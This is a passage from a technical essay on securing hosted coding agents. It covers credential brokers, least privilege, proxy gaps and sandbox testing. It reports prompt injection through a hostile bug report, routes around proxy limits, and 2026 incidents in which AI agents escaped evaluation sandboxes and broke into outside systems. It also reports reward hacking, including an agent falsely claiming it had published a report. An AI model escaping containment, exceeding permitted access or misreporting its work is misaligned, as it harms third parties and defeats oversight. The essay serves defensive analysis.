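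Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. But some programs needed more than two, and Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in the rules for opening a file. Tymshare made safe programs unsafe when it added permissions to these rules and broke legitimate ones when it added restrictions. Proxy operators have a similar problem. For example, Anthropic's block on GraphQL also disables common GitHub commands.

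Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but couldn't do the same for the billing file because they had no capability for it. In the checkout job, the employee could give the session permission to push to one named branch instead of access to their whole GitHub account.

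This would stop the agent from overwriting the main code, but the agent could still be confused about whom it is working for. Hardy's compiler wrote each kind of output at a known place in its code, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each, but a language model reads the employee's request and the bug report in the same context. If text in the report leads the model to push hostile code to the permitted branch, it uses the correct capability on behalf of whoever wrote that text instead of the employee.

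### One hour under an attacker's control

Suppose the bug report gives an attacker control of the checkout agent from 10:00 to 11:00, and the sandbox has some way to send data out. The attacker steals the payment key if the shop stored it as an environment variable, but can only direct the agent if a broker holds the key.

| | Stolen key | Brokered access |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until the shop cancels the key | Until the session ends or someone stops it |
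| Location | Any computer | The sandbox, through the provider's proxy |
| Logging | The payment service's log | The payment service's log, the session record and any proxy log |
| Revocation | Cancel the key and replace it wherever the shop uses it | Stop the session or delete the saved secret |
| Reachable operations | Everything the key permits | Whatever both the key and the proxy permit |

Keeping the key outside the sandbox helps most by limiting how long an attacker has access. A stolen key might work for months if nobody notices the theft, whereas an attacker with brokered access has to deceive another agent once the session ends at 11:00. But in the hour before then, a script making ten requests a second could still make 36,000 calls to the payment service.

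Some effects outlast the session. If the agent registers the attacker's web address for order notices, the payment service will keep sending them there. Some services also let a caller use one key to create another. The agent could then create a new key, read it in the reply and send it to the attacker. A filter that searches replies for the saved key would miss the new one, so operators should block any operation that creates credentials.

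Brokered access leaves more records than the use of a stolen credential, but each record looks less suspicious. A thief may call from an unfamiliar network address, while a deceived agent calls from the usual one. Anthropic notes that once an injection has led an agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". The session record is more useful to an investigator because it also shows what the agent read before the call.

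*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that ordinary keys work for anyone who presents them. It recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which also require the program to prove that it holds a private key. A copied token is useless without that key. As with a broker, though, an attacker who controls the agent can still get it to make harmful requests with valid proofs.

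### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege* in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They intended it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to overeager agents as well as deceived ones.

Premise 5 applies the principle to an agent's credentials. Let K be the operations a key permits, P the operations the proxy allows and T the operations the task requires. A thief with the key can perform everything in K. An attacker who steers the agent can perform only the operations in both K and P. Premise 5 is true when

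K ∩ P ⊆ T

which means that every operation the agent can perform with the key is one the task requires.

Suppose the test key can create orders, read them, cancel them and register addresses for notices, but the repair needs only the first two. Claude Code's proxy adds a network secret to any request for the right host, so by itself it doesn't limit which of these operations the agent can use. During the session, the attacker can do everything at the payment service that someone who had stolen the key could do. The shop could block the two unneeded operations with a proxy rule or use a key that doesn't permit them. The narrower key is safer because the payment service enforces the key's limits even if the proxy fails.

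But the operator may not know T when the job starts. The checkout fault might turn out to be in the code for cancelling orders, and then the agent would need to cancel some. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable when a company deploys it. The operator can start with narrow permissions and add more when the agent gets stuck, but that brings back approval prompts, and people may grant permissions out of habit.

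NIST also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, a standard for requesting detailed permissions as needed. The agent's software might request permission to cancel one specific order instead of any order, but the payment service would have to support such requests.

An attacker can abuse an agent's permissions to some extent even when they match the task exactly. The repair requires the agent to create test orders, so an attacker can have it create thousands of them.

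### What the GitHub proxy refuses

Claude Code's GitHub proxy serves only the repositories attached to the session, so instructions in the bug report can't get the agent to use the API to read the company's payroll code through the employee's account. The limit is strong because it takes effect before the agent reads anything hostile.

The proxy lets the agent push only branches, so it also blocks tags. A tag labels a particular version of the code, and many companies automatically publish a release when a new tag appears. Blocking tag pushes can therefore stop a deceived agent from sending code straight to customers. The block on GraphQL applies even if the customer supplies their own GitHub token.

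But Anthropic's proxy doesn't restrict which branches an agent can push to, so an agent working on `fix-checkout` can also push to the main branch or a colleague's branch. If the company publishes whatever reaches the main branch, an ordinary push could have the same effect as the blocked tag. A force push, which replaces a branch's history, could also destroy much of what the proxy's rule against deleting branches protects. Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention force pushes.

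GitHub's REST API may provide another way around these limits. Anthropic describes its branch and tag rules as restrictions on pushes and doesn't say whether they cover API requests. A user with enough access can use the API to merge pull requests, create tags and change a repository's branch protection rules. If Anthropic's proxy forwards such requests, an agent working for a repository administrator could turn off the protection and then push to the main branch. This is an inference from the documentation, and nobody has published a test. A company can reduce the risk by having people without administrator rights start the sessions.

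The company has to rely instead on GitHub's branch protection rules, which can require a second person to approve a change before it enters the main code. Saltzer and Schroeder call this *separation of privilege*. A lock that needs two keys is safer when different people hold them, because deceiving one person isn't enough to open it.

An agent that can push to only one branch may still be able to affect systems outside the repository. Many companies automatically run tests on each new branch, and the test service may hold credentials of its own. If a deceived agent changed the test script and pushed it, the test service would run the attacker's code with those credentials. The test service would be another confused deputy, on a machine that the agent's outbound proxy doesn't control. Companies can prevent this by testing agents' branches without deployment keys or other valuable credentials.

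### One secret for everyone in an environment

In Claude Code, a network secret applies "in every session that runs in the environment, whoever started it". On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator with the Owner role can share an environment with the whole organisation, and every member's sessions can then use its secrets.

Suppose the Owner saves the shop's live payment key in a shared environment so that the accounts team can issue refunds. A new developer who has never had access to payments could start a session there and ask Claude for a refund, without seeing the key or using prompt injection. A hostile bug report that Claude reads in any member's session could also get it to issue refunds, so each additional session gives an attacker another chance.

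Members may not know that their sessions can use a shared environment's credentials, because those without an administrator role don't see the network secrets section in its settings. An Owner can also share a previously personal environment. Its secrets belong to the environment, so a key saved for one person's work would presumably become available to everyone.

The payment service can't tell these people apart because they all use the same key. Saltzer and Schroeder call an entity to which a system grants permissions a *principal*, and describe it as the unit of accountability. With a shared key, the payment service treats the whole organisation as one principal. To find out who issued a refund, the shop would have to compare the payment service's log with its own session records. Deleting the key would stop the harmful session, but also interrupt everyone else using it.

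The shop can avoid most of this by keeping the live key in the personal environment of the person who handles refunds and putting only a limited test key in the shared one.

### Whose permissions should the agent have?

When the checkout agent pushes its fix, it uses the employee's GitHub access. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's Slack integration, Claude acts in a channel under an identity that belongs to the organisation rather than to any member. Whether an agent should inherit a user's permissions or have its own identity is an open question, and Anthropic uses both approaches in its products.

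The advantage of having an agent inherit a person's permissions is that it can't do more than that person can. A junior employee can't use the agent to open files they couldn't open themselves, and the company doesn't have to manage another set of accounts. *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that when a person starts a request, the agent's actions must stay within that person's permissions.

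But those permissions cover the employee's whole job, and the repair needs only a small part of them. The outside service's records may also attribute the agent's actions to the employee. Anthropic adds a session link to commits and pull requests so that a reviewer can find the run that produced them. But customers can turn the link off, and a deceived agent could probably leave it out because it is only text in the commit message.

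NIST argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. A company could then give the checkout agent less access than the employee, see which of the two made a change, and cancel the agent's access without locking the employee out. Similarly, Anthropic can revoke a Cowork session token independently of the user's credentials. A separate identity also suits agents that start on a schedule or in response to an alarm, without a user's request.

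An agent with its own broad permissions can become a confused deputy for everyone who can talk to it. If the Slack agent can read salary files, a junior employee in its channel might get them by asking. Tymshare's compiler overwrote the bills because it had a permission the user lacked.

A separate identity can weaken code review too. If a rule forbids people to approve their own changes, a fix that the agent submits as the employee needs a colleague's approval. If the agent submits the fix from its own account, the employee who started the job might be able to approve it alone. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat the employee as an author of the agent's work.

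Anthropic's engineers think the answer may be to combine the agent's identity with the person's. In one version, each request would identify both, and the service would allow only what both are permitted to do. The junior employee couldn't use the agent's access to salaries, and an agent working for an administrator couldn't use all of the administrator's rights. This would solve more of the problem than either identity alone, but services that accept only a plain key can't apply such a rule. Identifying both also wouldn't show whether the employee or the bug report had prompted the request.

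NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has a project on these questions. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed demonstrating how companies could apply existing identity standards to their own agents, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST published ten design tenets in October 2026.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles call for each agent to have a distinct identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent's own decisions, and deterministic access checks together. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations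 followed by a practice guide.

### Does a weak token stay weak?

Anthropic's engineers didn't rely on narrower tokens for Managed Agents, because they expected any assumption about what Claude can't do with one to go out of date. This had already happened to an assumption behind an earlier harness, which cleared Claude's context because Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too soon. Opus 4.5 didn't, so the resets became useless. An outdated assumption about a token would be worse because it could leave a security hole.

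Some evidence supports this objection. OpenAI's research agents built their message board using only credentials for installing packages. NIST also warns that agents with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials that give them more access. Through the automated tests, an agent with permission to push a branch could also gain much greater power.

A token permits the same operations however capable the model is. If the token has no permission to issue refunds, the payment service will refuse a refund request unless the service has a flaw. But a more capable model is better at finding such flaws and at combining permitted operations in ways the operator didn't expect. The operator therefore has to consider what each permission could lead to, and reconsider it as models improve.

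Even with a broker, the agent still composes the requests, and someone still has to decide which ones may carry the credential. If that decision is wrong, a narrow token gives the agent fewer permissions to misuse than a broad one. AWS considers least privilege at least as important for agents as for traditional systems, because agents work faster and at a larger scale than people.

Anthropic's objection is a good reason not to put a token in the sandbox just because it is narrow, but it doesn't justify giving a broker a broad token. Its engineers don't seem to disagree. Cowork's session token is narrower than the user's credentials, and Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data.

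## How far the boundary can be trusted to hold

The five premises describe how a hosted agent's surroundings should work, but a real system can have all the right parts and still let data out because someone left a connection open, a program misread a request, or a control stopped responding. Operators can check the sandbox before the agent starts, attack it to find flaws, and make it refuse all requests when a control breaks. Failures that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 show how much each of these measures helps.

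### Checking the sandbox before the agent starts

The simplest fault is a setting that differs from what the operator believes it to be. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security evaluations and broken into the systems of three real organisations. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left internet access open in an environment that both companies believed was closed.

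Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six, the earliest from April. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped expose the fault sooner. It also made the fault worse by telling Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access, which led Claude to mistake the real systems it found for parts of the exercise. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the network turns out to be open.

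Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside the environment. Anthropic has also added a classifier to its own evaluations. If the classifier detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

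A customer can run a similar check on a hosted runtime. Before giving the checkout agent any private code, the shop could start a session and try to reach a server that isn't on the allowlist. But such a check finds only faults someone thought to look for. For instance, a script that tests web connections would miss a gap in the handling of domain name lookups.

### Attacking the sandbox on purpose

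Adversarial testing looks for unexpected faults. Ghosh gives an unusually full account of such tests for Tracekit Box. Each of the 13 end-to-end checks that Box passed covers only one representative case. For example, one check confirms that the proxy refuses the cloud metadata service's address, but it doesn't cover the many other ways of writing that address.

Fuzzing covers more of those variations. Ghosh wrote 15 fuzz targets, each of which checks that one part of the system keeps to a stated rule. One rule is that the proxy must refuse a blocked address in any written form. The fuzzing produced nine findings, all of which Ghosh fixed. Six were in the outbound proxy's handling of addresses and credentials. The other three were:

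- Box and git could interpret the same set of file changes differently.
- The command in the signed record could differ from the command that actually ran.
- An error message could reveal part of a secret.

One of the nine turned up only in a run after the main fuzzing campaign had ended, so there may well be more to find.

Ghosh lists several gaps besides the lack of any test with a capable agent told to escape. Box doesn't use Firecracker's *jailer*, a program that confines the virtual machine software on the host, so an attacker who broke out of the virtual machine would face one fewer barrier. The key that signs Box's records belongs to the same user account as the main program, so another program under that account could forge a record, though the agent couldn't. All the tests used a single host with a handful of virtual machines. The tests are good evidence that Box stops the attacks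 Ghosh thought of, but weak evidence that it would stop attacks an agent invents itself.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tested and validated its evaluation sandbox before its agents got out in the July incident. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the package mirror that the sandboxes shared.

The agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face and obtained limited private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that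 led to the discovery.

Tests written by people are unlikely to cover flaws that nobody knows about, so Anthropic recommends having the model itself test the sandbox. Before an evaluation, the model studies the sandbox's configuration and tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic advises testing at length because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs, and a rare escape could occur in any of them. The result applies to the model that did the testing, so an operator would have to repeat the test for a more capable model.

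Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for other ways to complete it. OpenAI's figures support this. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

### When a control stops working

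A system *fails closed* if it refuses requests when a control breaks, and *fails open* if it lets them through. Suppose the outbound proxy crashes during the checkout job. If the sandbox has no other route to the internet, the agent loses its connection and the system has failed closed. If programs in the sandbox can connect directly instead, it has failed open.

Box fails closed in most situations. It won't start unless its signer is running, and if the signer later stops responding, Box refuses every new command and connection. If it can't save an important record, such as the use of a secret, it shuts down the virtual machine. A fault in the signer therefore stops all work, even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Operators can, however, choose to run Box without a signer, in which case it warns them and records nothing.

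A control can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a downloaded repository contained a settings file with a command that ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now has Claude Code read such files only after the user has agreed. In hosted runtimes, too, an install hook that runs before the agent's network restrictions take effect can avoid them.

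Monitoring can also fail open. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted a public chatbot, although it was meant to use only a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own report, the web proxy blocked the agent's direct request, but the filter on domain name lookups had a gap. After a test question worked, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more.

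The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI had introduced a rule for this situation only a month earlier. After the July incident it paused some of its training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported its new procedure in August. Staff must pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this rule applies to the most severe alerts, so the September alert may not have qualified. If it did, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allows. Either way, the monitoring worked, but the agent kept its connection because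 stopping it depended on a person's decision.

OpenAI responded by adding blocking controls at two independent layers. A second layer helps only if the same mistake can't disable both. OpenAI also abandoned training that model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again.

### Old components and new ones

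Anthropic reports that gVisor and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) held up, while its own allowlist proxy for Cowork failed. It concludes more generally that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It also counts seccomp, a Linux filter that limits the system calls a program can make, among the dependable components.

Some other evidence supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used misconfigurations, but it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach outside systems. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents also ran code in sandboxes hosted by another company, Modal. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as telling Reuters that a customer had left an endpoint open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's isolation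 had held.

But these are companies' statements about their own products, and Anthropic bases its general claim on its own record alone, which includes only the failures that someone noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. The public record is even less complete. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki site only after Reuters reported it.

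An agent that can leave through a badly configured proxy has no reason to attack the hypervisor, so a hypervisor's clean record may partly reflect a lack of attempts. Anthropic's article calling these components dependable also mentions that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, but it doesn't say what kind of sandbox. Anthropic doesn't seem to consider the matter settled, since it has moved its high-risk cyber evaluations to stronger isolation and asks unreleased models to try to break its virtual machine software.

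The July incident also complicates the lesson about building things yourself. Artifactory is an established commercial product, but OpenAI was using it as part of a barrier against agents trained to find security flaws. A component's age and wide use are reassuring only if other people have tested it in the role the operator gives it. Hypervisors and gVisor meet that condition because they are designed to contain hostile code, while a package service is designed mainly to distribute software.

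GitHub says that Copilot's custom firewall protects against common scenarios but "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". If the shop uses Copilot for the checkout repair, it should decide which credentials and code to give the agent on the assumption that a skilled attacker might get data past the firewall.

### What the incidents mean for customers

The failures at Anthropic and OpenAI happened in training or evaluation environments, where the agents behaved differently from those in customer products. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, and found that adding the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did, and it doesn't apply its evaluators'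 rules to customers who use those models. The tasks also differed, because agents in a cyber evaluation have to break into something, often thousands of times over, while the agent in the checkout job only has to make a repair.

These are good reasons to expect fewer escape attempts in customer products. But containment has to hold when an agent does try to escape, and production safeguards in the model or harness don't repair a gap in a network filter. A hostile bug report can also lead a customer's agent to attempt an escape it wouldn't otherwise try.

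All three kinds of control that failed have counterparts in customer runtimes:

| Incident | Control that failed | Counterpart in a customer runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations, April to July | Network configuration | The access level and allowlist that the customer chooses |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | A shared package service | A company's package mirror, or another service that many sandboxes can reach |
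| OpenAI's training agent, 20 September | A filter on name lookups | The provider's handling of DNS |

Anthropic's incident is the most relevant to customers, because any of them could make the same mistake on a settings page. Getting out of the sandbox required no software flaw and no unusual skill. The September incident is mainly a warning to providers, because only they can fix the filter in a hosted runtime, although customers can test whether name lookups leave the sandbox.

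The July incident is the least likely to recur in full. It took many agents with extremely hard hacking tasks, a service they could all write to, and several days in which nobody stopped them. Few of these conditions apply to a single agent that repairs a shop's checkout code for an hour. But a company that lets hundreds of agents write to the same package mirror would recreate some of them. It can avoid this by giving the agents read-only access.

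## What the restrictions cost in completed work

Restrictions that block an attacker can also keep the checkout agent from finishing its repair. If the agent can't download a library it needs, it may look for another source, build the library itself, or return a fix it never tested. The hosted design can therefore reduce how much work agents complete, in addition to slowing their starts and giving security teams less visibility. The most thorough measurement so far is in *Permission Denied*, by Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026). In August they released Boundary-Bench, a program that adds security restrictions to an existing benchmark and compares agents' results with and without them.

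### How Boundary-Bench works

The underlying benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling old software or setting up a web server. For each task, a program called a *verifier* checks whether the agent succeeded. According to Snorkel AI, version 2.1 revised 28 tasks, nine of them because they relied on internet resources that had changed.

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models, each in one harness. Claude models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 models in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and the other four in Terminus-2. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

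- **Control:** the agent runs as root, the administrator account, with open internet access and a writable filesystem.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, and the network and files stay open.
- **NIST-derived high:** all three kinds of restriction apply, based on security controls that NIST publishes.

At the strictest level, a proxy allows connections only to 205 domains, adapted from Claude Code's default allowlist, and to the address of the harness's own provider. The agent can't regain administrator rights, and it can write only to its workspace, temporary folders and a few folders the harness needs. Each run starts only after automatic tests confirm that every restriction works. The agent learns of the restrictions only from ordinary system errors.

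The study uses two measures. SR is the percentage of runs that pass, and C is the average cost of the model's work per task in dollars. For a restricted level,

ΔSR = SR(restricted) − SR(control)

ΔC = 100 × (C(restricted) − C(control)) / C(control)

ΔSR is a difference in percentage points, and ΔC is a percentage change. For example, Grok 4.5 passed 82.0% of its runs in the control condition and 74.9% at the strictest level, so its ΔSR is −7.1 points. One pass through all 89 tasks cost $46.20 in the control condition and $123.49 at the strictest level, so its ΔC is 100 × (123.49 − 46.20) / 46.20, or 167.3%.

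### What the agents lost

All 12 pairs solved less and cost more at the strictest level. Success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 points, and cost rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Five of the 12 show the range:

| Model | Success, control | Success, strictest | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | −9.7 points | +29.2% |
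| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | −12.3 points | +34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Either measure can be misleading by itself. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, but it solved a quarter fewer tasks, so its cost per solved task rose by about 55%. Grok 4.5 kept most of its success by spending nearly three times as much per solved task. At the strictest level, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well as Grok for less than half the money.

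The loss also depends on the harness. Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in Grok Build but 13.9 in Codex. A company that picks Grok for its small loss might not get the same result in a different harness.

Most of the drop in success came from removing root access. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success was 73.7% in the control condition, 61.4% without root and 59.4% at the strictest level. Hosted products can often let the agent keep root access because their main controls are outside the machine. Claude Code's cloud sessions seem to do this, since Anthropic describes a session loading its personal instructions from root's home folder. Customers of such products may therefore see a much smaller drop than the headline figures suggest.

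However, the last two points don't measure how much work the allowlist prevents. A task that had already failed for lack of root access couldn't fail again because of the network. The strictest level also restricts files and privileges further. Four pairs scored slightly higher there than at the non-root level, probably by chance.

### Tasks that the policy rules out

At the strictest level, seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks have no solution that complies with the policy. To find them, Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's own reference solution to each task under the restrictions. It still worked for 50 tasks, and they wrote new compliant solutions for another 32.

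Six of the seven tasks require the agent to write to a protected part of the filesystem. For example, two need a program in `/usr/local/bin`, and another two need packages in the system-wide Python installation. The seventh requires the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) in a dataset on Hugging Face, which isn't on the allowlist. Thirteen runs still passed this task by submitting the exact answer, 79586. In the case the paper describes in detail, the agent had never obtained the data. It may have memorised the number from training, and the verifier checked only that the number was there.

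Without these seven tasks, the drop in success ranges from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. These lower figures are more relevant to a company that can avoid giving its agents impossible tasks.

The verifiers caused some of the apparent failures. One task was to build the SQLite database program and make it available as a command. Agents built it in their workspace, but the verifier checked only the location where an administrator would have installed it. Davidovich and colleagues repaired five verifiers of this kind to check the workspace too, without relaxing any other check. At the strictest level, the pass rate rose from 0% to 80.6% on the SQLite task and from 0% to 19.4% on a second task, and stayed the same on the other three. The headline results use the original verifiers, so they overstate the average loss by up to about one point.

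In one of the three unchanged cases, agents had to install a statistics package for the R language and use it to estimate some values. The proxy blocked R's main package source in 31 of 36 runs, but agents eventually found the package in an Ubuntu repository on the allowlist. Nearly all then computed correct estimates, but each had installed the package where only its own script could find it. Every run therefore failed the checks that opened a new R session.

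Some compliant solutions depend on the riskiest entries on the list. Two of them download data from storage under `*.amazonaws.com`, the wildcard that would also let an agent following the hostile bug report send the shop's code to rented storage. Removing the entry would make a company safer but leave its agents fewer ways to finish such tasks.

### How blocked runs fail

On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. A failed run counts as a timeout if it used at least 95% of the task's time limit, an early stop if it ended unusually quickly for that task, and a wrong solution otherwise.

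| Outcome | Control | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Timeout | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Early stop | 2.4% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Agents very rarely gave up sooner. The added timeouts came mostly from the models in Terminus-2, while the Codex models mainly added wrong solutions. For the checkout job, a wrong solution is worse than a timeout, because the agent reports a finished repair and someone has to notice that it doesn't work.

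Much of the extra cost comes from the agent's persistence. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per level on each of two tasks, building a compiler and training an image classifier. On the compiler task, success stayed at 84%, but the typical run cost 2.9 times as much. On the classifier task, success fell from 90% to 29% and the typical cost tripled. In 97% of cases, the added cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data.

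The proxy's refusals also led to many repeated attempts. Among the 2,051 strictest-level runs with complete records, a third met at least one refusal of any kind. Runs that met a network refusal averaged 10.5 network refusals, while runs that met a privilege refusal averaged 1.4 privilege refusals. Some of the repeats were probably automatic, because package installers often retry failed requests. A bare "403" error also gives the agent no reason to stop. Hosted products could reduce repeated attempts by explaining the refusal. When Anthropic's GitHub proxy rejects a GraphQL request, its error message includes an alternative that works.

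A company can predict much of the loss before paying for a model. The 32 tasks whose usual solution broke under the policy accounted for 83.5% of the added failures. Success on those tasks fell by 15.8 points, compared with 2.0 points on the 50 tasks whose usual solution still worked. A company could therefore run its normal build and test scripts in the hosted sandbox without an agent, and if they fail, an agent will probably struggle there too.

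### What the figures leave open

Boundary-Bench covers one benchmark and reports the spread between models without confidence intervals. Because it made only three attempts per task, it advises against treating the spread as a ranking. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), changing only the memory and processor limits moved a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points, and Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points. Boundary-Bench used the same limits at every level, so those limits don't explain the losses it found. But extra memory particularly helped two tasks that are also among the 32 broken ones, so a larger sandbox might recover some of the lost success.

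The policy also differs from a customer's because Davidovich and colleagues deliberately didn't add any domains for particular tasks, whereas the shop would add its payment service. They didn't test credential brokers, so their results don't show how often a placeholder or a missing key makes a job fail. They also didn't measure whether the restrictions stop attacks. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the results yet.

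The study that comes closest to testing the network restriction alone is much smaller. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, ran one local model on tasks they wrote themselves. With no network route, all 12 harmless runs that needed the network failed and all 12 that didn't need it passed. When a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests on the agent's behalf, all 24 passed. The sandbox also had some read-only files, but the clean split suggests that the missing network caused the failures. Half the tasks needed the network by design, so the 50% loss doesn't predict what a real company would lose.

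That experiment also shows why the lost work is hard to recover safely. Sending requests from outside the sandbox restored every upload, but 4 of 36 attack runs then caused harm, compared with none when the network was closed. The outside program checked each request's destination but not its contents. In a follow-up, the researchers used a rule that permitted only an exact message. It stopped both attacks but rejected both harmless reports, because their line breaks were in a different form. A more flexible rule accepted the harmless reports and still stopped the attacks. After each of the exact rule's four refusals, the agent claimed it had published the report.

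A score can also fall because a restriction stops cheating. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding-tool company Cursor audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Cursor then hid the repositories' history and limited internet access. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. NIST mentions a similar case in which performance fell by about 15% after the evaluation company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which stores many benchmarks.

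Boundary-Bench's control runs had open internet access too, so some of them may have passed by finding an answer online. If so, the measured loss is larger than the drop in tasks the agents solved themselves. The shop's private checkout bug has no published fix, so this part of the loss wouldn't apply to it.

### Compatibility problems in hosted products

Benchmarks average over many tasks, but a company may lose most of its time to one tool that doesn't work behind the proxy. Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's user forum describe several such problems.

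| What fails | Product | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Package downloads with Bun, a JavaScript tool, and some other package managers | Claude Code cloud sessions | Another package manager |
| The `gh pr` and `gh issue` commands, which use GraphQL | Claude Code cloud sessions | Built-in GitHub tools or GitHub's REST API |
| GitHub's project boards, which only GraphQL can reach | Claude Code cloud sessions | None through the proxy |
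| Source archives from GitHub repositories not attached to the session, even public ones | Claude Code cloud sessions | Individual files, from a separate GitHub address |
| Scripts that read `GITHUB_TOKEN` and receive a placeholder | Claude Code cloud sessions | A real token that the agent can read |
| Programs that don't use the proxy settings | Codex cloud | Explicit proxy settings, which don't always help |
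| Tests that need a secret key | Codex cloud | A readable key, or tests that a person runs later |

Most of these take a few minutes to fix once someone knows the cause. The `GITHUB_TOKEN` problem is more serious because the easiest fix is to store a real token as an environment variable. The script then works, but the token is inside the sandbox, which makes premise 4 false. Someone fixing a compatibility problem can weaken security this way without intending to.

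Claude Code's proxy can add a stored key only to requests for services that accept connections from the internet, so the agent can't use one with a service that runs only on the company's private network.

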